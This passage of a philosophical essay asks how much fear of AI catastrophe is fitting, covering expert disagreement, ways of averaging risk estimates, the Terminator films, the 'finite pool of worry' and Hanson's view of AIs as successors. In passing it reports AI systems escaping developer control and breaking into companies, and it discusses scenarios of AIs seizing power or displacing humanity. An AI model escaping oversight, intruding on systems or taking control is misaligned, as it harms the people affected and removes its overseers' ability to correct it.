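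People also leave out parts of their arguments. Koçak and colleagues found that 76 percent of the conclusions in their whole collection relied on at least one unstated premise, and that about a third of the causal claims were unstated. So two people could talk for weeks without getting to the premise they disagree about.

Even with the same evidence, experts might still disagree because they started from very different probabilities. Ben Garfinkel observes in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* that some people who worry about AI seem to start near 50 percent and ask for evidence that it is safe, while others, like him, start low and wait to be persuaded to go higher. Suppose both kinds of people learn something that is three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Someone who started at 50 percent should move to 75 percent, while someone who started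 at 0.1 percent should move to only about 0.3 percent. Both have responded correctly, but they still disagree widely. To bring the second person to 50 percent, the evidence would have to be about a thousand times as likely if catastrophe were coming as if it weren't.

People who are new to the arguments change their minds more easily. On March 11, 2026, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for 13 minutes, talked for another 35 with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised counterarguments, and then there were questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares surveyed people before and after the event and could match both sets of answers for 89 of them. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies could develop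 AI largely unimpeded rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, and the average rose by 12 points. Among the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

The newcomers' confidence also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Across the whole audience, people whose estimates rose also tended to gain confidence, and Kestin and Soares take this link as evidence that people were updating their beliefs. It could also mean that newcomers had heard one side from a skilled speaker and did not yet know the best replies. We can't tell which from the survey, because nobody gave a matching talk for the other side, and the people who chose to come were already far more worried than AI researchers had been in 2023. We also can't tell whether anyone left more afraid,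 since the questions were about probability and priorities.

A newcomer could apply Carlsmith's rule about predictable changes of mind. If she expects that an hour with Soares would raise her estimate by 12 points and that an hour with Marcus would lower it by as much, she shouldn't let her estimate depend on which talk she happens to attend.

### A listener who cannot judge the arguments

The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who won a Fields Medal in 1998, has described being such a listener. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) says he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for AI safety because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He thinks of the debate as having layers, with the arguments that occur to everyone at first on the bottom, then the standard replies, then the replies to those, and so on. Until recently, he says, his own arguments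 against the risk came from the bottom layer.

Gowers also admits that he had avoided the subject for fear of what it might require of him. If he came to believe there was a 30 percent chance that AI would kill everyone within five years, he wasn't sure he could look his small grandson in the face without making a big effort to prevent it. This fear explains his earlier calm but doesn't justify it. Few listeners will get as far through the layers as he has, and many will have to rely on what other people think.

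Suppose Leila has found four informed people whom she trusts equally. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.1 percent, 1 percent, 10 percent and 50 percent. She could average their estimates in the usual way:

(0.001 + 0.01 + 0.1 + 0.5) / 4 ≈ 0.153

Or she could take the geometric mean, which multiplies the four numbers and takes the fourth root:

(0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5)^(1/4) ≈ 0.027

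The arithmetic mean is about 15 percent and the geometric mean about 3 percent. Under the proportional rule, the first figure merits nearly six times as much fear as the second, and under the square-root rule more than twice as much. With a 5 percent threshold, only the first merits any fear. Even if Leila knew everything about her four advisers, she would still have to decide how to average their estimates before she could know whether to be afraid.

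The two averages respond very differently to extreme views. If the most optimistic adviser says one in ten million instead of 0.1 percent, the arithmetic mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean falls to a tenth of what it was, about 0.3 percent. If he says zero, the geometric mean is zero, whatever the others say. The arithmetic mean is more sensitive to high estimates. Most of the 15 percent comes from the one person who said 50, and without that person it would be under 4 percent. The geometric mean also has a technical fault. If Leila uses it for the chance of survival too, she gets about 82 percent, and the two chances don't add up to 100. She can fix this by taking the geometric mean of the odds instead of the probabilities, which gives about 3.2 percent for catastrophe.

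Which average she should use depends on why she thinks the experts differ. If she thinks only one of the four understands the situation, and she has no idea which, she should put a quarter of her confidence in each figure, which makes her credence the arithmetic mean. If she thinks all four are making rough guesses at the same quantity, each as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, a geometric mean makes more sense because it lets such errors cancel.

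The first description seems closer to the truth about AI, since LeCun and Yampolskiy have different theories of what will happen rather than different readings of the same measurement. If so, low estimates reassure Leila less than one might expect. For her own credence to fall below 1 percent, she would have to be more than 98 percent sure that the adviser who said 50 percent is wrong. But she shouldn't trust everyone equally, or any crank who claimed that doom was certain could frighten her.

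### Standing firm or holding a range

Philosophers disagree about whether people with conflicting opinions should average them. The usual example in favor of averaging comes from David Christensen. Two friends of equal skill work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen argues that each should become much less confident, because neither has any reason to think the mistake is the other's rather than her own. Opponents of averaging say that the person who in fact reasoned well has better support for her answer and may stand by it.

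Standing firm is easier for the experts to defend than for Leila. Hubinger has seen work inside Anthropic that Marcus hasn't, and Marcus may think that people inside the company share assumptions they no longer notice. If one of them is right about this, he has a reason to discount the other's view. Leila can't use that reason without first deciding that he is right. If she just stands by whatever she felt before she heard of the dispute, she is relying entirely on her gut feeling and giving the experts' views no weight.

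She may be less helpless than this suggests, because she can check whether a person's earlier forecasts came true, whether they answer the obvious objections, and whether they are in a position to make the claim, which was Marcus's complaint. Track records don't all favor the calm side. Kestin and Soares note that AI reached the level needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad over a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted in 2021. *Will AI end everything?*, a talk about estimating the risk for oneself, left many listeners feeling that they could think about the question and didn't have to defer. The speaker wondered if this was like looking at modern art and feeling that your five-year-old could do it. People can feel able to judge the risk without being able to, as the newcomers' confidence at Harvard may also illustrate.

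Leila could hold a range of credences, from 0.1 to 50 percent, instead of settling on one number. This would be honest about how little she knows, but it would be a poor guide to how afraid she should be. If any fear that fits some number in the range is warranted, she can be nearly calm one day and terrified the next, and nobody can criticize her for either. If only the fear that fits the top of the range is warranted, she has to feel as though the most frightened expert were right. Using the bottom of the range would make the opposite mistake.

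A wide range is also hard to narrow. The threefold evidence that raised one person from 50 to 75 percent would change Leila's range to 0.3 to 75 percent, which is wider than before even though she has learned something. She does better with a smaller range, perhaps 3 to 15 percent, which covers the different ways of averaging. Under the threshold rule, this still leaves open whether she should be afraid. Under the other rules, some fear is warranted throughout the range, so complete calm would be too little fear and the terror that suits certain death would be too much.

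Leila's fear could still turn out not to be fitting. If her most optimistic adviser is right, she is like the swimmer beside the replica shark.

### Whether disagreement should calm or alarm

"Experts disagree, so don't worry" can be good advice for someone like Carla, who put the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent. If she learns that equally informed people say 1 percent, she probably has reason to be less afraid. But someone who had always classed AI catastrophe with Bigfoot should draw the opposite conclusion. On the narrow reading of the Simple View, that person's calm depends on outright disbelief, which is hard to defend once you know that many informed people put the chance at 5 or 10 percent and you can't say where they went wrong.

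It matters that they give it a sizable probability and don't merely decline to rule it out. Hamiel quotes a report from the research organization RAND, which could not show in any of its scenarios that AI would definitely threaten humanity with extinction, but "could not rule out the possibility". He replies that nobody ever rules out destruction. He is right that such a sentence means little by itself, since one could have written it about the Large Hadron Collider. But with stakes this high, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues, a failure has to be very improbable before we can safely ignore it. A listener who wants to ignore the risk from AI therefore needs good reason to think the skeptics are right, beyond the fact that they exist.

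It is harder to say whether disagreement merits anxiety of its own, apart from its effect on the estimate. A patient with a lump might hear from four doctors who all put the chance of cancer at 15 percent, or from four who put it at 0.1, 1, 10 and 50 percent, which she averages to about 15. Most people would probably be more anxious in the second case. If fitting anxiety depends only on the chance of the bad outcome, as it does under the p(1 − p) rule, the extra anxiety is a mistake, because the chance is the same in both cases.

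Kurth's account better explains the extra anxiety. At least one of the disagreeing doctors may know something that could help the patient, so she has more reason to ask questions and get another scan before the operation than she would if they agreed. She also has more to fear from the answer, since there may be a one in four chance that she will learn her risk is 50 percent. Disagreement can therefore make anxiety more fitting without increasing the danger, provided that someone can look into the disagreement.

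The AI case only partly meets that condition. Researchers can run tests, and governments can fund more of them, but Leila can't order one herself. If she has honestly tried to compare the experts without reaching a conclusion, further anxiety about their disagreement serves little purpose.

Axios also explains that inside a laboratory, a 10 percent chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while the public hears it as though Boeing's head of safety had announced a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. The public is right not to treat a vague 10 percent as smaller than a precise one. If you draw one ball from an urn and have a 10 percent chance of drawing black, your risk on that draw is the same whether you know the mix of balls or are guessing at it. But a guess is much more likely to change when new evidence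 arrives, so a person who feared AI because of Hubinger's 10 percent should expect to revise her fear more often than a nervous airline passenger with good crash statistics.

### Risks that are hard to study

Some guesses hardly change, however, because people never get the evidence to revise them. Garfinkel argues that this is why people who study threats to humanity worry most about the threats they understand least. When you first hear of a serious candidate, such as overpopulation in the 1960s, it may be reasonable to think there is a 10 percent chance that it is a major threat. If you could then study it thoroughly, you would have a 90 percent chance of ending up less worried. People can do this to some extent with climate change, using tested models and records of past temperatures. When Garfinkel wrote, people studying the threat from AI had to rely on rough analogies, vague concepts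 such as "intelligence", and programs that played video games. So worry about climate change could fall while worry about AI stayed near its initial level.

Garfinkel doesn't think this is irrational. He compares two slot machines. Each either always pays or never does, and you think each has a 10 percent chance of always paying. The first has a model number, so you call the manufacturer and learn that it almost certainly never pays. The second has no markings. You should now be more hopeful about the second machine, although you have learned nothing about it. Similarly, a person can rightly fear AI more than a better-understood risk and also expect that, if she understood both, she would probably find AI no worse. In Blatter's terms, her fear is warranted but probably doesn't fit.

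The argument depends heavily on the first guess. One commenter objected that many things sound like possible threats to humanity for a moment, and that about 99 percent of them soon look much less plausible. If those fell to a credence of 1 percent and the rest rose to certainty, the first guess should have been

0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.02,

or about 2 percent. Garfinkel answered that he had meant 10 percent only for the most plausible candidates, and that for something like the collapse of honeybees one should start below 1 percent. Another commenter thought that for a technology more powerful than people, even 50 percent might be a reasonable place to start. Nothing in the argument decides between them. It explains why a fear that began at 10 percent might stay there, but if 10 percent was too high to begin with, the fear has been too strong the whole time.

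AI has become easier to study since Garfinkel wrote, because researchers can now test systems that act on their own. The escapes that Marks mentioned are a kind of evidence nobody had then. They show that developers can lose control of a system, at least for a while, and anyone who had thought this very unlikely should now be more worried. Marcus asked for a believable account of how such a system would go on to kill everyone, and the escapes don't provide one.

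## The Terminator films and whether a fear's origin discredits it

Most people already know one story about how AI might try to wipe out humanity. In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), a computer system called Skynet becomes self-aware on August 29, 1997, and launches nuclear missiles at Russia. A critic may think someone's fear of AI can be dismissed just because it began with this film.

Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, argue that Skynet has helped make superintelligent AI a "charismatic" threat, and that people therefore risk worrying about it too much. They take the word from the sociologist Max Weber, who applied it to people whom others treat as having superhuman powers. Conservationists use it more loosely for animals. Many people care about saving the Siberian tiger, but few care about the sandy blind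 mole-rat, which is also endangered. Agar and Vilaça compare superintelligence to the tiger and climate change to the mole-rat.

Agar and Vilaça call new evidence about a threat an *intrinsic* cause of worry, and anything else that makes people worry more or less an *extrinsic* cause. In the television series *The Last of Us*, a mutated fungus infects most of humanity. The series would be an extrinsic cause of a viewer's fear of fungi, while a scientific paper documenting infections in mice would be an intrinsic one. Agar and Vilaça accept that ChatGPT gave people an intrinsic cause to worry a bit more about AI, but they suspect that extrinsic causes explain some of the increase in worry.

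They think this matters because of what the psychologist Elke Weber calls the "finite pool of worry". If people can only worry so much, then any excess worry about Skynet leaves less for less dramatic threats such as climate change.

Agar and Vilaça acknowledge that they don't estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is. They still conclude that people tend to overestimate how much worry it deserves, which doesn't follow. Suppose a man's worry about AI was 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, and a *Terminator* film raised it to 5. That is too high if the danger merits 3, but still too low if it merits 7. Agar and Vilaça allow that a film can bring worry about climate change closer to what the threat merits. They discuss *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), which showed a sudden ice age that climate scientists don't consider a serious possibility. The *Terminator* films may likewise have brought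 worry about AI closer to what the danger merits.

It is also unclear how much of the worry comes from films. New Humanist reports that the share of Britons who ranked AI among the three likeliest causes of human extinction rose from 7 percent in 2022 to 17 percent in 2023. Skynet was about equally famous in both years, but ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Films can also help people laugh off a danger, as Carlsmith did when he asked whether it was like *I, Robot*. Extinction by AI may be a charismatic threat, but Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) write that messages about it haven't produced sustained public action, and that concern rises when messages describe nearer harms, such as lost jobs.

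### When an origin undermines a fear

Rejecting a belief just because of where it came from is the *genetic fallacy*, and people can make the same mistake about fear. Suppose a woman dreams that her brakes fail, and the next morning she is afraid to drive. If the brakes are leaking fluid, her fear is fitting. But it isn't warranted, because she could just as easily have had the dream if the brakes were sound. If a mechanic then finds the leak, her fear becomes warranted too, even though it began with a dream.

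A fear's origin undermines its warrant if the cause was just as likely to produce the fear had there been no danger, and the person has no other evidence. Fear that comes only from *Terminator 2* meets both conditions, since the studio would have made the film whether or not AI was going to be dangerous. But this doesn't show that AI is safe. Suppose Tom put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2 percent after reading about it, then raised it to 20 percent after watching the film. When he realizes that the film caused the increase, he should go back to 2 percent, not to zero.

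The case is harder if Tom goes on to study the research and it seems to support his 20 percent. He now has evidence, but the film may have made him too easy to convince. He could ask whether he would accept equally good evidence of a boring danger, or find out whether people who never cared about the Terminator films are as alarmed by the same research.

The film may also have led Tom to fear the wrong thing. Agar and Vilaça point out that a language model is very unlikely to find America's nuclear launch codes in text from the internet. That is a good reply to someone afraid of Skynet, but the models Marks described broke into real companies without launch codes, and a system could be dangerous without being self-aware or hating anyone. A different fear of AI may therefore be fitting even if Tom's fear of robots with machine guns is not.

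In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) remembers fearing as a child that the shapes in his dark bedroom were creatures who meant him harm. When he turned on the light, he saw a pile of clothes on a chair, or a lampshade. He compares people in 2025 to that child. The dark would have frightened him whatever was on the chair, so his fear was almost no evidence of what was there, but it did give him a reason to turn on the light.

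Some critics trace fear of AI to evolution rather than to films. According to Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety* (2017), human minds are too alert to unknown agents because, in the past, a stranger might well have been hostile. Ghost stories draw on this alertness, and the article compares the fear it produces to what people feel on the Grand Canyon's glass platform. But we know the platform is safe because engineers designed and tested it, not because fear of heights evolved. Fear of snakes probably evolved too, and it is fitting when the snake is a viper. The comparison counts against fear of AI only if we already have reason to think that AI is as safe as the platform.

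Other critics point to the culture the warnings come from. *Big Bang, Low Bar* cites a *Washington Post* article that traced the idea of existential risk from AI to "the fringes of tech culture" and quoted critics who thought it sounded more like religion than research. New Humanist suggests that some advocates treat preventing extinction as a sacred value, which they won't weigh against costs, and warns of a moral panic. These may be good reasons not to take the advocates' word for it. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) adds that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010, but also points out that a serial doom-monger can still be right, so we have to examine the arguments as well as the people making them.

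The origins of calm about AI can be questioned too. The economist Robin Hanson, who thinks most fear of AI is misplaced, writes in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* that people usually escape alarm about the future through a simple faith that it is all science fiction. If a fear is suspect because it came from a film, so is calm that comes from having seen the danger only in films.

### Whether fear of AI displaces other worries

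If worrying about AI made people worry less about climate change, that wouldn't make the worry about AI unfitting, but it could be a good reason to talk about AI less. Researchers have tested whether one worry displaces another.

The most direct test for AI comes from Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various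 harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
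| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If extinction headlines distracted people from present harms, the figures in the last three rows should be negative. Only one is, and it just missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051) and didn't appear again in the larger third study. The first study even found a small increase in concern about immediate harm, which fits the title of a blog post on these results, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*. Participants also rated immediate harms as likelier than existential ones whatever they had read, so the Terminator films hadn't made extinction seem to them the most likely harm.

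This is good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people forget about bias or job losses. But the participants rated risks and didn't report how worried they felt. They also answered soon after reading, whereas a film franchise could have influenced people over decades. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the result leaves open whether talk of extinction affects funding and regulation. A government could move money between problems without any voter worrying less about them. Finally, the hypothesis concerned AI's other harms, while Agar and Vilaça's main example is climate change.

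For climate change, the evidence at first seemed to favor a finite pool of worry. In Discover's *Understanding the Climate State of Mind*, Elke Weber attributes drops in American concern in 2001 and 2008 to the September 11 attacks and the financial crisis. Grist (2010) describes a California study in which fewer of a county's residents named the environment as the most important issue when unemployment there rose. But that question allows only one answer, so a man who loses his job may start naming the economy even if he is as worried about the environment as before.

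The pandemic allowed a better test, because it gave almost everyone a large new worry at once. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Of the four measures of how serious they thought climate change was, three didn't change significantly and the fourth fell by only 0.1 on a five-point scale. In June 2020, after three months of lockdown, 55 percent called climate change the bigger threat to the future of the world and 33 percent chose COVID-19. Yet the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" had fallen by more than half, from 0.145 to 0.064 percent.

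These questions were mostly about belief. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023), Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Elke Weber, asked people in the United States, Italy and China about worry itself. As people worried more about COVID-19, they paid less attention to climate change but didn't worry about it less. The researchers concluded that attention may be finite, but that there is little evidence that worry is. However, *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites research in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts.

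The sentence Agar and Vilaça quote from Weber's *What Shapes Perceptions of Climate Change?* (2010) to explain the finite pool is also about attention and doesn't mention worry. If attention is the limited resource, the *Terminator* films may draw some headlines and conversations away from climate change without making anyone less worried about it. That would still be a real loss, but every cause, including climate change, takes attention from others. In *Experience-based and description-based perceptions of long-term risk*, Weber (2006) warned that raising concern about global warming might lower concern about other risks.

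### Descendants who are not like us

Hanson, too, explains fear of AI by its origin, but he also questions whether what people fear would be bad. His Quillette article *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) argues that people are "othering" AIs, or treating them as a hostile group of outsiders, partly from prejudice against metal minds and partly from fear of change. In another Quillette article, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he says that AIs will be our descendants because they will inherit our culture, including our humor, music and laws, and culture now shapes human behavior more than DNA does. He thinks an instinct to fight our descendants because they are strange is an evolutionary mistake.

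His argument in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* doesn't depend on calling AIs our children. Human values vary enormously between cultures and have changed at about the same pace as technology and the economy. He expects that pace to increase more than fiftyfold within a century or so. Our human descendants will therefore soon have values very different from ours, and may become more powerful than us while we are still alive. Anyone who thinks it would be terrible for AIs with strange values to take over should find the ordinary future terrible too.

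If Hanson is right, better forecasts can't settle whether the fear is fitting. Danger requires harm to something valued, so if it isn't bad for strange descendants to replace us, fearing it isn't fitting even when the probability is 99 percent. Some people welcome the prospect. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls them "AI successionists". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes growing support for the idea that AIs should succeed humanity, though some supporters explicitly oppose destroying people.

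The appeal to evolution is the weakest part of Hanson's case. If wariness of strangers is suspect because it evolved, so is the instinct to favor one's descendants. People can also have good reason to fear their descendants, as a couple does when their violent son has threatened to kill them.

Carlsmith similarly replies that some differences merit fear. If Bob differs from you in that he likes to murder people, it is reasonable to be afraid when he gains power. Carlsmith also separates the fear that AIs will kill everyone or seize power by force from the fear that they will create a future with nothing of value in it. Hanson's point about strange values bears mainly on the second fear, because a person killed by an AI loses her life even if the AI enjoys things we value, such as music. A reader of Hanson's post objected that "all humans die" seemed an important difference between the two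 futures he was comparing, and that he hadn't clearly listed it.

When it comes to killing, Hanson and Carlsmith do disagree about probability, since Hanson doesn't say that a massacre would be fine. He thinks it is unlikely because companies test their AIs and because law and competition will restrain them. Most working adults could in principle kill all the retirees and take their savings, and he thinks they refrain mainly because they fear punishment and disapproval, not because they are kind. He puts the chance that a single AI will suddenly improve itself and take over at well under 1 percent. Carlsmith doubts that laws would still protect people if AIs held most of the hard power. He also thinks Hanson is too quick to conclude that AIs trained to fit into a human economy will have roughly human values.

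The second fear is harder to answer. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we can infer little from a mind's training about what it will want once it is far more powerful. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) objects that this proves too much, because the same would be true of any descendants whom selection or culture had changed. In a debate that Lantz retells in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, a participant called Katja answers that an AI could have any values, while human values have limits, possibly because we are particular biological creatures. Hanson thinks anthropology shows that those limits are very wide.

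Even if Hanson is right about that, it doesn't follow that we should be calm, because, as Carlsmith points out, we would also have reason to fear a future whose people held values that would horrify us even after we fully understood them. Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them. We are, but nearly everyone is glad of their own values, and beings who wanted to maximize suffering would be too. Carlsmith suggests asking whether the Greeks themselves would approve of us after thinking it over. If Aristotle would have come to see that slavery was wrong, then a change that might have frightened him was not a loss by his own standards. Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he denies that reasoning has had much to do with how values change.

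Hanson takes seriously a possibility between massacre and mere strangeness, in which AIs honestly earn most of the world's wealth and people live comfortably but no longer run civilization. This would be a permanent loss of control, and so an AI catastrophe as defined here, but it isn't obvious how bad it would be. Old people hand over the world to the young in every generation, and few of them regard this as a disaster. If AIs instead subjugated people and gave them no say in their own lives, that would be bad whether or not the AIs were our descendants.

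Someone who gives a single probability of catastrophe may therefore be adding together outcomes that merit very different feelings. Suppose Ben's 10 percent consists of a 6 percent chance that AIs kill or subjugate everyone and a 4 percent chance that people peacefully lose control. If Hanson convinces him that the peaceful outcome wouldn't be bad, only the 6 percent remains a danger. If Ben had feared both outcomes equally, his fear should fall by two-fifths under the proportional rule.

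## Waiting on a relative's surgery and fear that fits but does not help

Even if Ben is right to fear what remains of his 10 percent, his fear may do nobody any good. Fritz describes a case, High-Stakes Surgery, in which anxiety is bound to be useless. Someone you love has just had an operation, and they are equally likely to be happy and healthy or to have suffered serious, permanent harm. Nobody can change the result now, and you can't learn it for another five minutes.

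Fritz thinks anxiety is clearly fitting here, by which he means that your evidence supports it. (Blatter would call it warranted but unfitting, like the investor's fear for her money.) Most people would agree that being anxious makes sense. But the anxiety can't help your relative, and it makes the five minutes worse for you.

### Why prudence opposes most fitting anxiety

Fritz argues that almost everyone would be worse off if they felt all the anxiety that fits. He assumes that anxiety always counts somewhat against a person's well-being, because it is unpleasant. He thinks nearly all philosophers can accept this, whether they believe a good life consists of pleasure, of getting what you want, or of several goods such as knowledge and friendship. So anyone who thinks all this anxiety would be good for us has to find a benefit that outweighs the unpleasantness.

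The obvious benefit of anxiety is that it makes people careful. If you are anxious that you left the stove on, you check it. Anxiety can help even when you can't prevent what you fear, as when an investor who can't stop a market crash diversifies her investments. But being careful achieves nothing while you wait for a relative to come out of surgery, and Fritz thinks most fitting anxiety is like this. One objection is that anxiety might conceivably help even in such cases, since someone watching a hostage crisis on television might think of exactly the right words to end it. Fritz replies that a stranger on the subway might also give you a lot of money because you look sad, and that this is no reason to feel sad there.

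A second possible benefit is that fitting emotions are good in themselves. Many philosophers think it is good for a person to have true beliefs, and perhaps it is also good to have emotions that match the world. Fritz grants this for the sake of argument and describes a case he calls Sad Book. You have just finished a book about historical atrocities, and you are sad. You could distract yourself and end the sadness sooner than is fitting, without forgetting the atrocities or causing problems later. He thinks you would plainly be better off if you did, because your beliefs would still be accurate and you would feel better.

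Fritz adds that you could make up for the lost sadness by feeling a more pleasant emotion that fits something else. This is less convincing, because if sadness is a good response to an atrocity, delight at a friend's wedding doesn't seem to replace that sadness, just as knowing the capital of Peru doesn't replace knowing that your brother is ill. But Fritz doesn't need this second point, because it is enough that one more evening of sadness would do you less good than an evening without it.

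The third suggestion is that anxiety is part of being a good person, and that being a good person is good for you. Fritz replies by changing the surgery case so that, as you wait, someone injects you with a drug that temporarily removes all your anxiety. You don't become a worse person, because you care about your relative as much as before. He takes this point from the philosopher Nicolas Bommarito, who thinks that virtue requires certain concerns and commitments, and that emotions are usually only signs of them.

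Kurth has answered a similar objection by saying that people who never felt anxiety might be unable to care fully about others. Fritz allows that this may be true, but it doesn't follow that a good person feels *all* the anxiety that fits. Good people have to divide their limited attention sensibly, while a danger merits fear however busy they are. Even if virtue did require so much anxiety, he doubts that a life of constant distress would be better for the person living it than a happier life with a few faults.

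These replies show that nobody has a duty to herself to be anxious about everything that merits it, but not that she should give up any particular fear. A woman who can't cope with worrying about cancer, war, her job and AI all at once might reasonably keep the worry she can do most about.

### Whether anxiety fits only when there is something to do

Fritz assumes that anxiety can be fitting even when it is useless. Kurth's later condition may imply that it can't, because it requires that the anxious person have reason to assess the threat further and reduce their exposure to it. Fritz says that Kurth "might be interpreted" as holding that only anxiety about practical matters is fitting.

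In the waiting room you can neither assess the threat nor reduce it, so on this reading your anxiety isn't fitting, which is hard to accept. Two brothers waiting for news of their mother may love her equally and know the same facts, though only one has the phone number of a nurse on the ward. It would be strange if only his anxiety were fitting, and stranger if it stopped being fitting when the nurse went off duty.

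Perhaps the condition requires less. A man locked in a cellar has a reason to get out even though he can't, and both brothers may have a reason to find out how their mother is even though they can't yet. On this reading their anxiety fits, but the condition excludes very little. Almost any bad outcome that your evidence leaves unsettled gives you some reason to want to know more about it and to avoid it, so the view would hardly differ from the Simple View.

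Kurth (2018), in *The Anxious Mind*, also says that anxiety is mainly about the future. When people seem anxious about something in the past, such as a silly remark they made at last night's party, he suggests that they may instead regret it or be anxious about its consequences. Similarly, a woman waiting for news of her husband might be anxious about how she will look after him if he can't walk, and she has reason to start thinking about that. But much of her anxiety is about whether he has been harmed, and Kurth's suggestion doesn't show that this part is fitting.

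Fritz's second objection is that the condition seems to rely on the wrong kind of reason. Any help anxiety would give you in deciding what to do looks like a benefit of being anxious, as the money is in his billionaire example.

This objection is weaker than the first, because having reason to act on a threat is different from being helped by anxiety. A bomb disposal technician has reason to examine the bomb and protect herself, so her anxiety meets the condition even if it makes her hands shake. If the billionaire paid one of the brothers to be anxious, the brother's anxiety would be useful to him but still wouldn't meet the condition on the strict reading. Fritz acknowledges that someone could defend the condition this way, but he thinks they would have to explain why practical relevance should matter to fit at all.

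If, as Kurth's account suggests, being anxious means seeing a situation as one that calls for caution and inquiry, then an anxious person is partly mistaken when neither is possible. So Kurth isn't confusing fit with usefulness. But being anxious also means seeing an outcome as bad and uncertain, and the brothers are right about both, so the surgery case is still good evidence against a strict version of his condition.

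### Anger that is apt but makes things worse

Even if a fitting fear is bad for someone, it doesn't follow that she should try to get rid of it, and Fritz leaves open whether she should. He mentions a view on which standards of fit have no real authority over us, so we should do what is prudent whenever the two conflict. More moderate views give fit some weight.

In *The Aptness of Anger*, Srinivasan (2018) asks the same question about anger. She begins with a 1965 Cambridge Union debate between the novelist James Baldwin and the conservative editor William F. Buckley about whether the American dream had been achieved at the expense of black Americans. Buckley agreed that their situation was dastardly, but urged them to be practical and warned that a radical confrontation would end in a fight. Srinivasan grants, for the sake of argument, that anger often harms the people who feel it, but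 points out that it can still be *apt*, her word for fitting. Anger is apt when it responds to a real moral violation that the person knows about, is motivated by that violation, and is in proportion to it.

Srinivasan thinks apt anger has a value of its own, like the appreciation of beauty. Someone could have all the correct moral beliefs and do everything morality requires, but feel nothing about injustice. She doesn't say this person has done anything wrong, but she thinks something is missing. Victims who give up their anger to protect themselves are therefore making a sacrifice, even if it is worth making. Anyone who tells them they must make it has to explain why prudence matters more than aptness, and she thinks critics of anger seldom do.

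Fritz and Srinivasan can both be right, because he is asking what is good for the person who has the emotion, and she is asking what that person ought to feel, all things considered. The reader in Sad Book may be better off distracted and still lose something by it. But the size of the loss matters, and someone who puts down an upsetting book at bedtime loses much less than someone who has never felt anything about injustice.

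Srinivasan also thinks it can be insulting to point out that a person's anger is harmful. Suppose a man who has cheated on his partner tells her not to be angry because her anger will only make him cheat more. He may be right, but he has wronged her twice, because he has treated her anger as a practical problem and ignored what it is about. Srinivasan uses the term *affective injustice* for cases where victims of injustice have to choose between apt anger and their own safety, and she counts having to make that choice as a further wrong. In an interview, *The Aptness of Anger* (Srinivasan and Law, 2025), she says that a friend can sincerely and sensibly advise someone not to get angry, but that the need for such advice is part of the injustice.

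In a footnote, Srinivasan extends the idea to apt sadness, hopelessness and despair. Extending it to fear seems natural too, but the comparison is limited because anger is apt only if someone has done wrong, while fear requires only a danger. Nobody has wronged the brothers in the waiting room, and a nurse who suggests that they read a magazine isn't asking them to put up with an injustice. The same would be true of people who feared an asteroid. Fear of AI is closer to Baldwin's anger if Coxon was right that the companies are gambling with other people's lives. In that case, people who know about the gamble and have to suppress their fear to get through the day bear a burden that someone else imposed on them.

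### When anxiety helps

Anxiety might have been useful in the operating room. Kurth gives the example of Henry Marsh, a neurosurgeon who has performed over 400 brain operations and still gets anxious. When Marsh is deciding whether to remove more of a tumor and risk damaging healthy tissue, he treats growing anxiety as a sign that he should stop. A surgeon like Marsh and the patient's family are anxious about the same harm to the same person, but only the surgeon can use that anxiety during the operation.

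Kurth calls unease about a difficult choice *practical anxiety*. One of his examples is the eighteenth-century abolitionist John Woolman, whose employer told him to write a bill of sale for an enslaved woman. Woolman was uneasy but wrote it, and as he did so he became so anxious that he told his employer and the buyer he believed slavery was inconsistent with Christianity.

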